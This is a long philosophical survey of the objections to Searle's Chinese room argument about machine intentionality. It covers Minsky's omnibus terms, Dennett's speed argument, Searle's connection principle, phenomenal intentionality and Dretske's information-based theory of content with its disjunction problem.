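Pylyshyn's other charge is that we can't state precisely what entitles us to say that people refer to things when they talk. Arguments against the intentionality of computers therefore "typically reduce to argument from ignorance". If we knew what justified us in saying this about people, we could check whether the same justification applied to a computer.

We don't know this, but we can sometimes tell who has a condition without knowing its cause. Doctors could tell who had smallpox long before anybody knew about viruses. Searle thought he could tell, in his own case, that he didn't understand Chinese. Several commentators objected that he was relying on intuitions, and that people once had strong intuitions that the earth was flat. He replied that his not understanding Chinese was "a plain fact" about him, and that getting rules for shuffling Chinese symbols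 didn't change it.

This seems a fair reply for the man in the room. A person who can't read Chinese doesn't need a theory of reference to know it. But we can't check from the inside whether a robot understands, or whether the system that includes the man does, so Searle needs some other sign there. For animals, his sign was that they behave intelligibly and resemble us physically. The psychologist John Marshall called our resemblance to chimpanzees "a rather weak fact on which to build such a momentous conclusion". He pointed out that Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, denied in 1636 that animals know anything of the sounds they hear. Mersenne thought that sounds move them as a weight moves the wheels of a clock, even though he could see, as Searle could, that dogs have eyes and noses.

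Marshall also asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon. Searle would have to compare it with ours, and for that he would need a description of what the two have in common that didn't mention carbon or silicon. He had no such description. A theory of which processes matter, whatever carries them out, would provide one, and people in artificial intelligence were trying to find such a theory.

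Pylyshyn's point about ignorance also counts against optimists, including him. He saw "no reason to doubt" that once engineers had built a suitable robot, we would be as justified in attributing intentionality to it as we are to people. But if we can't say what justifies attributing it to people, we can't be sure that the robot will meet the same standard. His best support is that we usually attribute meaningful states to a system because doing so best explains what it does. That may be a good reason, but Searle would ask whether the explanation is literally true, as it is of people, or only convenient, as he thinks it is of thermostats.

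### The robot that stops thinking

Searle would credit a convincing robot with a mind only until he learned that it ran on a formal program. Howard Rachlin, a behaviourist psychologist, thought this showed "how cognitive concepts can serve as a mask for ignorance", since people say that the robot thinks only until they find out how it works. By the same reasoning, Rachlin said, if physiologists discovered all the functional properties of the human brain, this would unmask the "human robot", and we might as well stop crediting each other with intentionality.

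Searle didn't take up this point. He said that he had only the usual objections to extreme behaviourism, and that in his own case there often were pains underlying his pain behaviour. But the rest of what he wrote contains an answer. We should change our minds about the robot because we discover that it has only a formal program, which Searle believed he had shown to be insufficient for a mind. A full account of our neurons would not show that we have only a formal program. Similarly, a jeweller who takes a yellow nugget for gold until an assay shows that it is pyrite isn't using the word "gold" to mask his ignorance.

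The comparison works only if the assay is reliable, and Searle's assay is the Chinese room argument. Whether he is right to withdraw the word depends on whether that argument succeeds against the robot, so Rachlin's charge adds little to the existing objections to the room. It does show how much Searle's treatment of the robot depends on the thought experiment, because he withdraws the word even though the robot's behaviour hasn't changed.

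Rachlin proposed to keep words like "thought" and "intentionality" as names for patterns of behaviour, which leaves no hidden cause for them to cover. In his example, a robot that had heard a story should laugh and cry in the right places, know when the story was over, ask questions about it, and perhaps behave differently later if the story had a moral. He thought that if it passed all such tests, we would say it had understood, even if we opened it up and found "a piece of stale cheese". This view has a counterintuitive consequence, which Rachlin accepted. He imagined a normal adult's brain wired up to tape recorders and teletypewriters. It would be no better than an ordinary computer at working the equipment, and he concluded that it could not think, because a machine that can't behave like a human being "cannot, by definition, think". Most people would expect the brain's owner to be thinking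 about what had happened to her.

### One word for many processes

Marvin Minsky, of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, raised a deeper doubt about the word. Searle had written that people have beliefs, that devices such as thermostats and telephones don't, and that any theory of the mind that denies this is false. Minsky imagined a biologist of an earlier century similarly insisting that people are alive and that locomotives and telegraphs are not. Biologists have since built a successful science on energetics and information processing, without using the notion of being alive. They also replaced "self-reproduction" with more exact ideas about encoding, translation and recombination, which explain how sexual animals have offspring. Such animals don't quite reproduce themselves, since a child is not a copy of either parent.

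Minsky suspected that "mean" and "intend" would go the same way. In his view, a mind has many parts, and each interprets, or misinterprets, what it can detect of the others' activity. We need a simple model of these interactions for everyday use, so we create "omnibus terms" that each cover a whole class of them. Then, he said, the terms "become reified", and we start to think that each word must name one thing. It then seems natural to ask whether a machine has that thing and which physical principle produces it, and Searle's view begins to look plausible.

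Minsky made up an article from 2063 to show how the future might see the matter. It reports measurements of belief on a continuous scale, where stones score near zero, thermostats score 0.52, and the highest human score so far is 67.9. In theory, something could be believed with an intensity of 3600, so the scientists are "chagrined to learn that men in fact believe so poorly". Minsky added that this was a joke and that he didn't think a one-dimensional scale would help much.

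Searle answered that even if a future science placed people and thermostats on one continuum, people literally have beliefs under our *present* concept of belief, and thermostats don't. He rejected a comparison with the discovery that solid tables are not what they seem, because physicists had learned new facts about the microstructure of tables, whereas we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats.

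Searle is right about the everyday word. Biologists no longer use "alive" in their theories, but horses are still alive and locomotives are not. But Minsky's claim was about what a science of the mind can explain with such words, and to answer it Searle needs more than everyday truths. He says that intentionality is a biological phenomenon like lactation, produced by causal powers that scientists could in principle discover. Some people have headaches and thermostats don't, yet it would be a mistake to look for a single causal power that produces headaches, because dehydration, eye strain and brain tumours have little in common. If intentionality is like that, we can't settle whether a machine has it by finding one causal power.

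Minsky made a similar point about the man who memorizes the rules. He said Searle was still looking for "him" in the study of the mind, as biologists once looked for "life" in the study of living things. But a normal mind, Minsky said, has many parts that don't understand each other. Searle replied that there is no understanding unless some part attaches meaning to the symbols. By using the word "attach," though, Searle already assumes that meaning is something added to the processing, which Minsky doubted.

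Minsky called his account of omnibus terms a conjecture, and he offered no evidence that aboutness is more like headaches, which have many causes, than like smallpox, which has one. The history of "life" shows that a word can name a real difference and still be too coarse for science, but it can't show that "intentionality" is such a word.

### Mysticism and the mental fluid

Martin Ringle, a computer scientist at Vassar College, accused Searle of taking refuge in "what can only be termed mysticism". He also considered two possible meanings of "causal powers".

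The phrase might refer to the direct physical link between a nervous system and the world. When a person looks at a tree, light from the tree affects what happens in her brain, but a programmer can type a description of a tree into a computer that has never been near one. Ringle agreed that states with no such link might not count as cognitive, but the remedy would be to give the computer cameras and other sensors. He saw no reason to insist on living tissue unless Searle could name something that a rod or cone in the retina does and a photoelectric cell doesn't.

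Alternatively, causal powers might be the powers of neurons to produce sensations such as pain. Ringle doubted that intentionality requires sensations, but he thought the argument failed even if it does. So far as we know, only living things have had sensations, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could. Someone in antiquity could have argued in the same way that only organic creatures such as birds and insects can fly. Ringle also complained that Searle kept calling intentionality biological without saying what sort of biological phenomenon it is.

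Searle said that Ringle had misread him as claiming that no computer could simulate the physical properties of neurons. Searle believed that anything can be formally simulated, and that whether the simulation also duplicates the causal features is an empirical question in each case. The correction is fair, but it doesn't say what the causal features are, so it gives readers no alternative to Ringle's two meanings.

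The philosopher Richard Rorty compared Searle to a Catholic who defends transubstantiation, the doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ at Mass. The believer says that a consecrated host has special causal powers, and that a similar ceremony or similar lives among the faithful could not make up for their absence. Searle likewise says that brains have special causal powers, and that a machine without them could not make up for their absence by behaving like a brain. Rorty asked how Searle could know this, and suggested he knew it "in the same way, presumably, as the orthodox theologian knows things".

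Searle replied that any sound argument can be matched by a silly one of the same form. "Socrates is a dog, all dogs have three heads, so Socrates has three heads" doesn't undermine the familiar proof that Socrates is mortal. For his parallel to work, Rorty would have to show that Searle's premises are as unfounded as the theologian's. Hardly anyone would deny those premises, which were that people have mental states, that they have brains, and that their brains produce the mental states. But Rorty was asking about a different claim, that *only* something with the causal powers of a brain can have intentionality. On the trivial reading, Searle can know this without relying on unfounded premises, but the claim then doesn't help him rule out machines.

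The title of Dennett's (1980) *The milk of human intentionality* makes fun of Searle's comparison with lactation. Dennett granted that Searle "can't really view intentionality as a marvelous mental fluid", and guessed that he was trying to capture the point of view of a conscious agent. Pylyshyn joined in, asking whether we should test for intentionality by titrating brain tissue. He said that milk has a definite chemistry, so it's no surprise that only certain processes make it, but nobody has shown that referring to things is like that.

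Searle denied that intentionality is a fluid. He said that beliefs and visual experiences are states, processes and events that the brain causes and that take place in its structure. He compared them to the elasticity of an inflated car tyre. The tyre's microstructure causes the elasticity even though no single electron is elastic, and nobody finds this mysterious. He wrote that he didn't know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and "apparently no one else does either", but he thought it fairly evident that it does. When he looks at a tree, light from the tree sets off a series of neural firings that ends in a visual experience of a tree. If something else set off the same firings, he would have the same experience, though he would be hallucinating. He concluded that what goes on inside the brain is enough to give the experience its content.

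This is a good answer to the charge of mysticism. Doctors could reasonably say that aspirin relieves pain decades before anybody discovered how. The tyre also shows that a whole can have a physical property that none of its parts has. But engineers can work out from the rubber and the air pressure why a tyre springs back, and can predict whether one made of a new material will do the same. A doctor who knew only that aspirin works could not have said that some other compound would fail. Searle's knowledge that brains produce intentionality is much like that doctor's knowledge of aspirin, so it gives him no basis for saying which other things can't produce it.

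### Causal powers that somebody could detect

In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) proposed his own account of the brain's causal powers, based on speed. A brain has to keep up with events to get a body safely through the world. Computers that do one thing at a time are too slow for tasks such as recognizing patterns and searching memory, which need a great many processors running at once. Dennett cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the best parallel machines of the day. The largest supercomputers have long since passed that rate. More speculatively, Dennett suggested that if molecules inside each neuron do some of the computing, chips might never keep pace. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that the molecules couldn't pass on their results quickly enough for this to matter. Dennett admitted that this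 argument was inconclusive at best, but he still thought it would be foolish to bet against the conclusion that only an organic brain can do the job in time.

He then asks us to imagine two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower because it is made of beer cans tied together with string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through traffic. The fast machine therefore has a causal power that doesn't come from its program alone and may well depend on its material, and anyone with a stopwatch can detect that power.

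Searle meant a different power. He told Dennett in a letter that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", and wrote elsewhere that a robot might get on perfectly well in the world and still be a "total zombie", with no mental states. Dennett concluded that the powers Searle cares about have "no telltale effect on behavior".

Suppose surgeons open your head and find silicon chips. According to Searle, this would show you, but nobody else, that silicon can produce intentionality, because you know that you have it. If the surgeons found chips in a stranger's head, they couldn't take his normal behaviour as a reason to think he had a mind. Dennett asked how Searle could then be sure that all *organic* brains produce intentionality. Perhaps the brains of left-handed people only mimic it. We couldn't find out by asking them, since their brains might be Chinese rooms. Searle says the question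 is empirical, but Dennett thought it a strange kind of empirical question that is "systematically bereft of all intersubjective empirical evidence".

Dennett describes the missing effects as "internal or external", but the passages he quotes from Searle concern only inputs and outputs. Anyone can observe the internal differences between a neuron and a chip, and Searle thinks that some of these differences matter. So far, nobody can observe which ones do. This is a serious problem, but it might be temporary.

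Searle held that some other mechanism might produce our behaviour without intentionality, but he also said that mental states are causes, just as the elasticity of a tyre is. An electric motor can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine can, but the petrol engine still moves the car it is in. It is therefore a mistake to argue that natural selection could not have favoured intentionality because an animal with a counterfeit that produced the same behaviour would survive just as well. Natural selection could have favoured brains with intentionality because that was how those brains produced useful behaviour. But selection depends only on behaviour, so the history of our species gives us no evidence that our brains have what Searle means and not a counterfeit. For that evidence, he has to rely on what each of us knows from our own case.

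### Leaving it unexplained on purpose

Another possible answer to the critics is that intentionality can't be explained in simpler terms. Dale Jacquette, in *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room* (1990), argues that it is "a primitive irreducible relation" that biological phenomena exemplify, whereas Searle holds that it is itself a biological phenomenon. If Jacquette is right, an account of the mind isn't defective for leaving intentionality unanalysed. Every theory has to leave something undefined. Set theorists, for example, don't define set membership.

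But set theorists can leave membership undefined because they have axioms from which they can work out a great deal about it, including when two sets are the same. Calling intentionality primitive answers the demand for a definition, but it doesn't settle whether a computer's states can be about anything. Jacquette doesn't use the claim that intentionality is primitive to rule machines out. He thinks the Chinese room fails as a counterexample and poses no real threat to artificial intelligence.

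### When a placeholder is respectable

Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 for whatever in the germ cells accounts for inherited characteristics, and deliberately left its nature open. The word soon proved useful anyway. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used the breeding records of fruit flies to map genes along a chromosome. He assumed that the further apart two genes lie, the more often they separate when the flies breed. Suppose that genes A and B separate in 5 per cent of offspring, and B and C in 3 per cent. A and C should then separate in about 8 per cent if B lies between them, or about 2 per cent if C lies between A and B. Counting the flies shows which order is right. By the time biologists identified the genetic material as DNA, in the 1940s and 1950s, they already knew a good deal about what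 it had to do.

"Vital force" did much worse. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch came to believe that no machine could rebuild itself from a part like this, and that a non-physical agent, which he called entelechy, was directing the process. But nobody could use entelechy to predict the next experiment, because it fit either result. If the embryo recovered, entelechy had guided it, and if it didn't, entelechy had failed. Biologists eventually rejected entelechy but kept Driesch's important discovery about embryos.

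The standard example of an empty explanation comes from Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium makes people sleep, and they applaud when he answers that it has a dormitive virtue. His answer is useless as an explanation, but it is a reasonable hint about where to look, because it locates the cause in the opium and not in the patient's expectations or the hour of the day. Chemists found morphine in opium early in the nineteenth century. The candidate could also have tested whether another plant had a dormitive virtue by giving it to people and seeing whether they fell asleep.

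A placeholder can be respectable if we can recognize the thing it stands for without already having a theory of it, and if the word helps us find out something about new cases. "Intentionality" meets the first condition well. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici proposes to define it by pointing to examples. We notice that we want to describe the thought that it is raining, the sight of a tree and the wish for a cup of coffee as being "of" or "about" something, and we let the word stand for whatever we are noticing. People picked out water and gold in this way long before there was any chemistry. Searle was close to this view when he told a critic that he wasn't looking for a criterion of the mental. He said he knew what mental states are at least partly by having them.

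A definition by example doesn't guarantee that the examples have one nature. People called green stones "jade" for centuries before a chemist found in 1863 that they were two different minerals. Minsky raised this possibility, and only research could settle it. A definition by example also isn't enough to classify a new specimen. An assayer can compare an unfamiliar yellow metal with known gold because he knows which properties to compare, but we don't know which features of our own thoughts to look for in a machine. Aboutness might depend on what the thoughts do, how they are connected to the world or what they feel like, and a machine might match us in one of these respects but not the others.

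This limits what most of the critics can claim. Pylyshyn, Ringle and Rorty show that Searle can't explain how brains produce intentionality, and they question how he could know that something else doesn't, but this doesn't suggest that our thoughts aren't about anything. Dennett's left-handers raise doubts about our knowledge of other minds, but each left-hander can still think about the weather. Only Minsky and Rachlin challenge intentionality itself. Rachlin denies that there is any state behind the behaviour, which is hard to believe. Minsky's suggestion is easier to accept, but even if he is right, our thoughts are still about things, and scientists will need several explanations of this, not the single one Searle expected.

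The charge also doesn't refute the Chinese room argument, which is that a man could run the program without understanding Chinese. Searle complained that some commentators took the brain's causal powers to be his argument against strong AI instead. The Chinese room argument may fail for other reasons, but it doesn't depend on knowing what those powers are.

The charge is strongest when Searle says which things lack intentionality. In his reply to Pylyshyn, he called it evident that water pipes and toilet paper will turn out not to have the brain's powers, and added that this was an empirical claim, though he had no experiment to support it. He was probably right about toilet paper, but to make the same claim about a robot with sensors and a good command of Chinese, he would have to say what an experiment should look for.

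## Whether the word stands for consciousness

Some critics thought that Searle's word "intentionality" really stood for consciousness. They suspected that the Chinese room is convincing because a computer seems to have no conscious experience. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) say in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that most philosophers in recent decades assumed that consciousness and intentionality were independent features of the mind. If the critics are right, someone who says that a machine means nothing by its words is really saying that it has no conscious experience, and she needs evidence for that.

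### Anxiety about nothing

Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested a test in 1980. Suppose that the man in Searle's room runs a program that simulates someone with undirected anxiety, which isn't about anything. It is hard to believe that this makes him or the room feel anxious. We doubt it just as we doubted that the room understood the Chinese stories, even though undirected anxiety has no intentionality for the simulation to lack. Wilensky concluded that Searle's argument has nothing to do with intentionality as such.

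He also found some states harder to credit to a computer than others. He didn't much mind hearing that a computer knows or understands something. Belief bothered him a little more, and love, hate, rage, pain and anxiety much more. He found hate, which has an object, about as hard to accept as undirected anxiety, which doesn't. He thought his discomfort increased with how subjective the state was.

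Searle accepted the example. He said that he could have argued about pains, tickles or anxiety, but that these interested him less and people in artificial intelligence wrote less about them. His position is consistent, because if a program is never enough for a mental state, it isn't enough for understanding or for anxiety, and we should expect the same reaction to both. Wilensky's test therefore shows that the thought experiment works without aboutness, but not that a lack of feeling is what we notice in the original case.

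### The "weasel-word"

Harnad, who had rebuilt the argument without the word "intentionality", makes the same point more strongly. He says the argument depends on treating "conscious" and "mental" as synonyms, and that Searle obscured this by persistently using the "weasel-word" "intentional".

His reason is based on Searle's test for understanding, which is to run the program himself. If the program could give Searle an understanding he was unaware of, his honest report that he understood nothing would be no evidence that he lacked understanding.

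Harnad concedes that Searle "really has no defense" against a critic who says that the man in the room understands Chinese unconsciously. He thinks Searle doesn't need one, because we can speak of unconscious mental states only in a being that is otherwise conscious, so a toaster's unconscious states aren't mental. But the man is otherwise conscious, so this doesn't rule out unconscious understanding in him. Harnad's more relevant point is about how much someone could do unconsciously. We sometimes find that our fingers can dial a phone number we can't recall, but he says that someone who exchanged letters for a lifetime in a language he couldn't consciously read would be more like a sleepwalker, and that this is not what we mean by understanding a language.

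The man's consciousness also shows that the missing thing would have to be some particular experience rather than consciousness in general. In an online discussion of his *Minds, Brains and Turing* (2011), Harnad said he thought it was the feeling of understanding Chinese, which Searle would know he didn't have.

William Robinson replied in the same discussion that we don't need the feeling to tell that the man doesn't understand Chinese. Suppose someone passes him a slip that says, in Chinese, that he can have a hamburger whenever he likes by pressing a green button. Following his rules, he sends back a thank-you note in perfect Chinese. But he doesn't press the button, even as he gets hungrier, because he doesn't know he has a reason to. Robinson thought this was enough to show that he hadn't understood the slip. Harnad agreed that the man can respond to the symbols only with more symbols,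 but denied that this is how the man can be sure he doesn't understand them.

Robinson's example weakens the argument from checking, since other people can find out about the man's failure too. In any case, we can't always learn what something is from how we check for it. Someone in the dark may be able to find his keys only by touch, but keys aren't a kind of touch. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. They sometimes wake from a dream certain they have understood something important, then find that it was gibberish.

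Harnad therefore needs a stronger claim, which he had made in 1991. He wrote that if it weren't like anything to be in a state that is about something, the difference between "real" and "as-if" intentionality would "vanish completely".

### What this does to other minds

Harnad held that only the being itself can tell whether it has experiences, and he accepted that there is therefore "in fact no evidence for me" that anyone else has a mind. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, considers this a reason to reject Harnad's view. He would sooner give up the assumption that private experience is what makes a state mental than the claim to know that other people think.

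Hauser also finds Harnad inconsistent. Harnad wanted to replace Turing's test of conversation with a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must do everything people can do with words and objects. He recommended it partly on scientific grounds, but he also said that neither test provides evidence of a mind. If neither does, it is hard to see how one could be the better test.

Harnad thought the Chinese room argument didn't work against such a robot, because Searle can't be the whole system if it includes a camera. Harnad added that if Searle did the camera's work by looking at things himself, he would see them. Hauser replies that Searle might have blindsight. People with this condition, which damage to the visual part of the brain can cause, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. If blindsight is a kind of seeing, then the man with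 the rulebook may have "blind understanding" of Chinese. If it isn't, Searle could do the camera's work without seeing, and the argument works against the robot as well as it did against the computer.

This seems a good reply to Harnad's claim about robots, but Hauser's argument about other minds goes too far. He says that if something could behave exactly as we do without having a mind, then behaviour can't be good enough evidence of one. But smoke is good evidence of fire, even though a theatre's smoke machine can make it with nothing burning. We can hold both that understanding involves experience and that conversation is evidence of experience, stronger in some cases than in others. Harnad came close to this view in 2011. He thought it unlikely that a robot could match us over a lifetime without feeling anything, though he still thought nobody else could ever know for sure.

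### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Wilensky took away aboutness and kept feeling, and we can also do the reverse. A woman in dreamless sleep feels nothing, but she still has a belief about the Yangtze, that it flows through Wuhan, since people don't lose their knowledge of geography every night. If the man in the room runs a program that simulates her asleep, he doesn't come to believe anything about the Yangtze. The intuition that the program isn't enough therefore still holds without feeling, just as it did without aboutness.

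Someone who thinks that "intentionality" stands for consciousness could answer that the belief is about the Yangtze only because the woman can wake up and think about it. Searle didn't say this in 1980. He wrote then that some mental states are unconscious, and that the distinction between intentional and non-intentional states cuts across the one between conscious and unconscious states. But Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, defended what he called the connection principle, which says that an unconscious state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. In outline, the argument is this:

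1. Every state with intrinsic intentionality represents its object under some aspect, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O.
2. Facts about his behaviour and his neurons don't settle which aspect it is. He would reach for the same glass in either case.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except what is going on in the neurons.
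4. So an unconscious state can have an aspect only because it could become a conscious thought that has it.

The sleeping woman's belief passes Searle's test, but much of what cognitive science describes doesn't. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children's brains contain principles about possible grammars, and the vision scientist David Marr held that the brain constructs a "primal sketch" of the scene before the eyes. Nobody can bring these principles or this sketch to mind as they can a memory, so on Searle's view neither is about anything. He wanted to replace such explanations, as biologists after Darwin replaced the idea that a plant turns its leaves to the sun in order to survive. Their explanation is that a hormone turns the leaves, and plants whose leaves turn survive better.

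In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether the states they study count as mental. They could call them "functional" and carry on as before. According to Dennett's *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993), Searle answered that hearts and other organs have no functions either, only effects that we happen to value. Dennett points out that airplane wings would then really be for flying, because engineers designed them for it, but eagles' wings would not. A biologist who called eagles' wings display racks for feathers would be no further from the truth than one who said they were for flight.

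Dennett also imagines that neurophysiologists find one state of a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where a fly is, and another that seems to represent the best route to it. By the connection principle, these states are about the fly and the route only if the spider is conscious. Searle said he had no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious. The scientists could therefore describe everything the states do and still not know whether they are about anything.

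The argument's steps are also hard to combine. If neurons can't settle an aspect, and an unconscious belief is nothing but neurons, then the belief has no aspect while it is unconscious. Searle treats such a belief as a disposition to produce a conscious thought. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that potential consciousness doesn't preserve the aspect the way actual consciousness does. The missing aspect matters because unconscious beliefs affect what people do. A woman driving home may turn left because she believes the bridge is closed, even though she is consciously thinking only about her sister. Her belief explains the turn only if it represents the bridge as closed while it is still unconscious. Prata (2022), in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, concludes that Searle's argument is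 incompatible with unconscious mental causes.

Experiments on subliminal perception raise a similar problem. In 1980 the psychologist Anthony Marcel showed people three words in a row, such as "tree", "palm" and "wrist". When they could see "palm", it didn't help them recognize "wrist", because "tree" had already led them to read "palm" as the plant. When he hid "palm" by flashing a pattern right after it, it did help, which suggests that the hidden word had activated both of its meanings. Critics doubted that participants in such experiments were really unaware of the words, and later researchers who checked this more strictly found smaller effects that faded within a fraction of a second. Searle could reply that people would have been conscious of the word if it had been shown for longer. But a state that carries both meanings of "palm" at once doesn't look much like a potentially conscious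 thought.

The argument's second step is open to doubt as well. Shani (2007), in *Consciousness and the first person*, says this step assumes that only conscious states have aspects intrinsically. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say that Searle's argument is just that he can't think of anything else that would distinguish original intentionality from a fake. Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, offers an alternative that defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. He uses Ruth Millikan's idea of a proper function, which is roughly what a thing's ancestors did that explains why there are still things of its kind. The spider's states could then be about the fly whether or not the spider feels anything. Searle can't accept this because he denies that there are any functions in nature, a view few biologists would want to share.

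Even if all these objections succeed, consciousness could still have something to do with aboutness. Dennett himself thinks consciousness is very important, but he regards it as "an advanced or derived mental phenomenon" that depends on simpler states that are already about things.

### Aboutness from experience alone

Other philosophers have since argued for the opposite order. PhilPapers' *Phenomenal intentionality* describes their theory as the claim that all original intentionality comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave one of its best-known arguments in 2002. They imagine a phenomenal duplicate of you, a creature whose experience is exactly like yours throughout its life. It might live on another planet or be a brain in a vat. Suppose that you see a picture hanging crooked on a wall. It will seem to the duplicate too that there is a crooked picture in front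 of it, and it will be wrong if it is in a vat. The argument then goes like this:

1. You and your duplicate have exactly the same experience.
2. Your experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there, and the same is true of the duplicate's.
3. So you share some content, namely that a picture is hanging crooked.
4. You don't share your surroundings or your causal connections to pictures.
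5. So experience is enough to give a state some content, whatever it is connected to.

The argument is persuasive about perception, because it is much easier to imagine a brain in a vat that is mistaken about a picture than one whose experience isn't of anything. But someone who thinks content depends on how a brain processes information could reply that the duplicate must process information much as you do to have the same experiences, and that this shared processing explains the shared content. To answer this, Horgan and Tienson need a duplicate that has the same experiences but works quite differently inside, and their opponents may doubt that one is possible.

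Experience also doesn't seem to be enough for reference. Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, might have a duplicate in a vat that has never had a connection with Jospin. The duplicate would have thoughts that seem just like hers, but they would hardly be about him. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference to particular people and substances depends on the thinker's surroundings. They claim only that experience determines another kind of content, which Ava and her duplicate share.

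For the theory to cover understanding, thinking has to involve an experience of its own, beyond sounds and images. Galen Strawson asked in 1994 whether a Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French have the same experience when they listen to the news in French. It seems clear that they don't, although the same sounds reach them both. The difference is close to the one between Searle reading English and Searle matching Chinese symbols. But the Frenchman may simply hear the sounds as separate words and picture what they describe, in which case the example doesn't show that he experiences the meaning itself.

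The strong version of the theory holds that phenomenal intentionality is the only kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, relatively few people hold this view, among them David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici. An earlier edition of the entry raises the difficulty that there may not be enough conscious states to account for all intentionality. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the approach a "nonstarter" as a general account because so much intentionality is unconscious. Uriah Kriegel answers that only conscious states have aboutness of their own. An unconscious belief has a derived kind, because an ideal interpreter, who is conscious, would attribute that belief to the person. On his view, the sleeping woman's belief is about the Yangtze in much the way that a sentence is.

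### What each view implies for a machine

Robinson imagined a robot that feels nothing but has done his shopping for years. It knows the bus timetables and which brands are reliable, and when it says that it has connected the new speakers to the receiver, it has. Robinson thought it obvious that the robot understands the word "speakers". In his view, its lack of feelings would matter to whether we may dismantle it, but not to whether its words mean anything. Harnad replied that by "understanding" he means both cognitive capacity and feeling, so a robot with no feelings wouldn't understand.

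They agree about everything the robot can do, so part of their disagreement is about a word. The rest is about whether anything besides our interpretation makes the robot's states about speakers. Searle's connection principle implies that nothing does, unless the robot could become conscious. On Kriegel's view, the robot could have the derived kind of aboutness that our own unconscious beliefs have, which is much more than Searle allowed in 1980. On Dennett's view, or with Gillett's definition, the robot's states could be about speakers even if the robot felt nothing, and to tell whether they were, we would have to look at what they do or at how the robot came to have them.

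So if "intentionality" stands for consciousness, anyone who says that the robot means nothing must show that it isn't conscious. Searle's report from the room shows at most that running the program didn't give *him* a certain experience. Dennett makes a similar point about a thought experiment from Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, in which doctors replace your brain with chips, as in Pylyshyn's example. In one version your experience shrinks to nothing, while you hear your own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Searle took this as a case in which the chips reproduce your behaviour without producing consciousness. Dennett answers that the voice might belong to a new consciousness that uses your name and remembers your life. You couldn't detect this new consciousness, and the doctors couldn't tell from the outside whether there were two minds, one or none.

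The evidence would have to come from a theory of consciousness. Researchers can flash the same word so that people sometimes see it and sometimes don't, and look for what differs in the brain. If they found a process that always accompanied awareness, they could check whether a robot had anything like it, though they would still have to decide how similar it had to be. Even if the robot had a similar enough process, that wouldn't establish what it meant, because a robot could feel the undirected anxiety Wilensky describes and still understand no more Chinese than Searle does.

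## Attempts to say what makes a state about something

Jerry Fodor expected physicists to complete their list of the basic properties of things one day. He thought the list might include spin, charm and charge, but surely not aboutness. He concluded in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else. He was not denying that people have beliefs. Segal, in *Keep Making Sense*, remarks that undergraduates often confuse reducing the mental to something else with eliminating it. He quotes Fodor's comment that refusing to admit that there is an engine is not a useful response when a car engine pings.

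A naturalistic theory of content is meant to meet Fodor's demand by explaining what makes a state about something without using "about", "means" or any similar word. It may mention causes, probabilities or natural selection. Paul Grice's account of meaning doesn't qualify. Grice said, roughly, that a speaker means something by a remark if she intends it to affect her hearers through their recognizing that intention. This uses what her intention is about to explain what her words are about, but it doesn't explain what makes the intention about anything.

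Philosophers often test these theories on a frog. When a fly passes, cells in the frog's visual system enter an active state, R, and its tongue darts out. The same thing happens when a small dark pellet passes. R might be about a fly, or food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. If R means that there is a fly, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If R means only that something small and dark is moving, the frog is right but unlucky. The philosopher Bergman adds that R doesn't seem to be about pellets, even though a pellet may well cause it reliably.

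Any theory of what makes a state about something has to allow for mistakes. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that many philosophers think nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. For example, someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may see it as a cat. The paper caused that mental state, but the state is about a cat, so a state's content can't simply be whatever caused it.

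### Information and the disjunction problem

An old answer is that a thought is about whatever it resembles. Dennis Stampe argued against this in 1977 with a photograph of Judy that looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the photograph is of Judy, it seems, because she played the right part in causing it. Similarly, smoke means fire because fire causes smoke, and the rings in a tree stump show the tree's age because trees usually add one a year.

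Fred Dretske developed this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, R carries the information that there is a fly only if the probability of a fly, given R and the background conditions, is exactly 1. Suppose R occurs a hundred times in a frog's life, 95 times because of a fly and 5 times because of a pellet. Then P(fly | R) is 0.95, so R doesn't carry the information that there is a fly. But P(fly or pellet | R) is 1. If content is just information, R means "fly or pellet", and the frog wasn't mistaken even when R was caused by a pellet.

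Fodor called this the disjunction problem. We can't solve it by lowering the required probability to, say, 0.9. "Fly" would then pass, but "fly or pellet" would pass more easily, because "A or B" is never less probable than A. It seems reasonable to say that R's content depends only on what happens in normal conditions, and that ponds don't normally contain pellets. But a pellet can trigger R in perfect light at close range. If our only reason for calling these conditions abnormal is that the frog gets it wrong, we have assumed that R means "fly".

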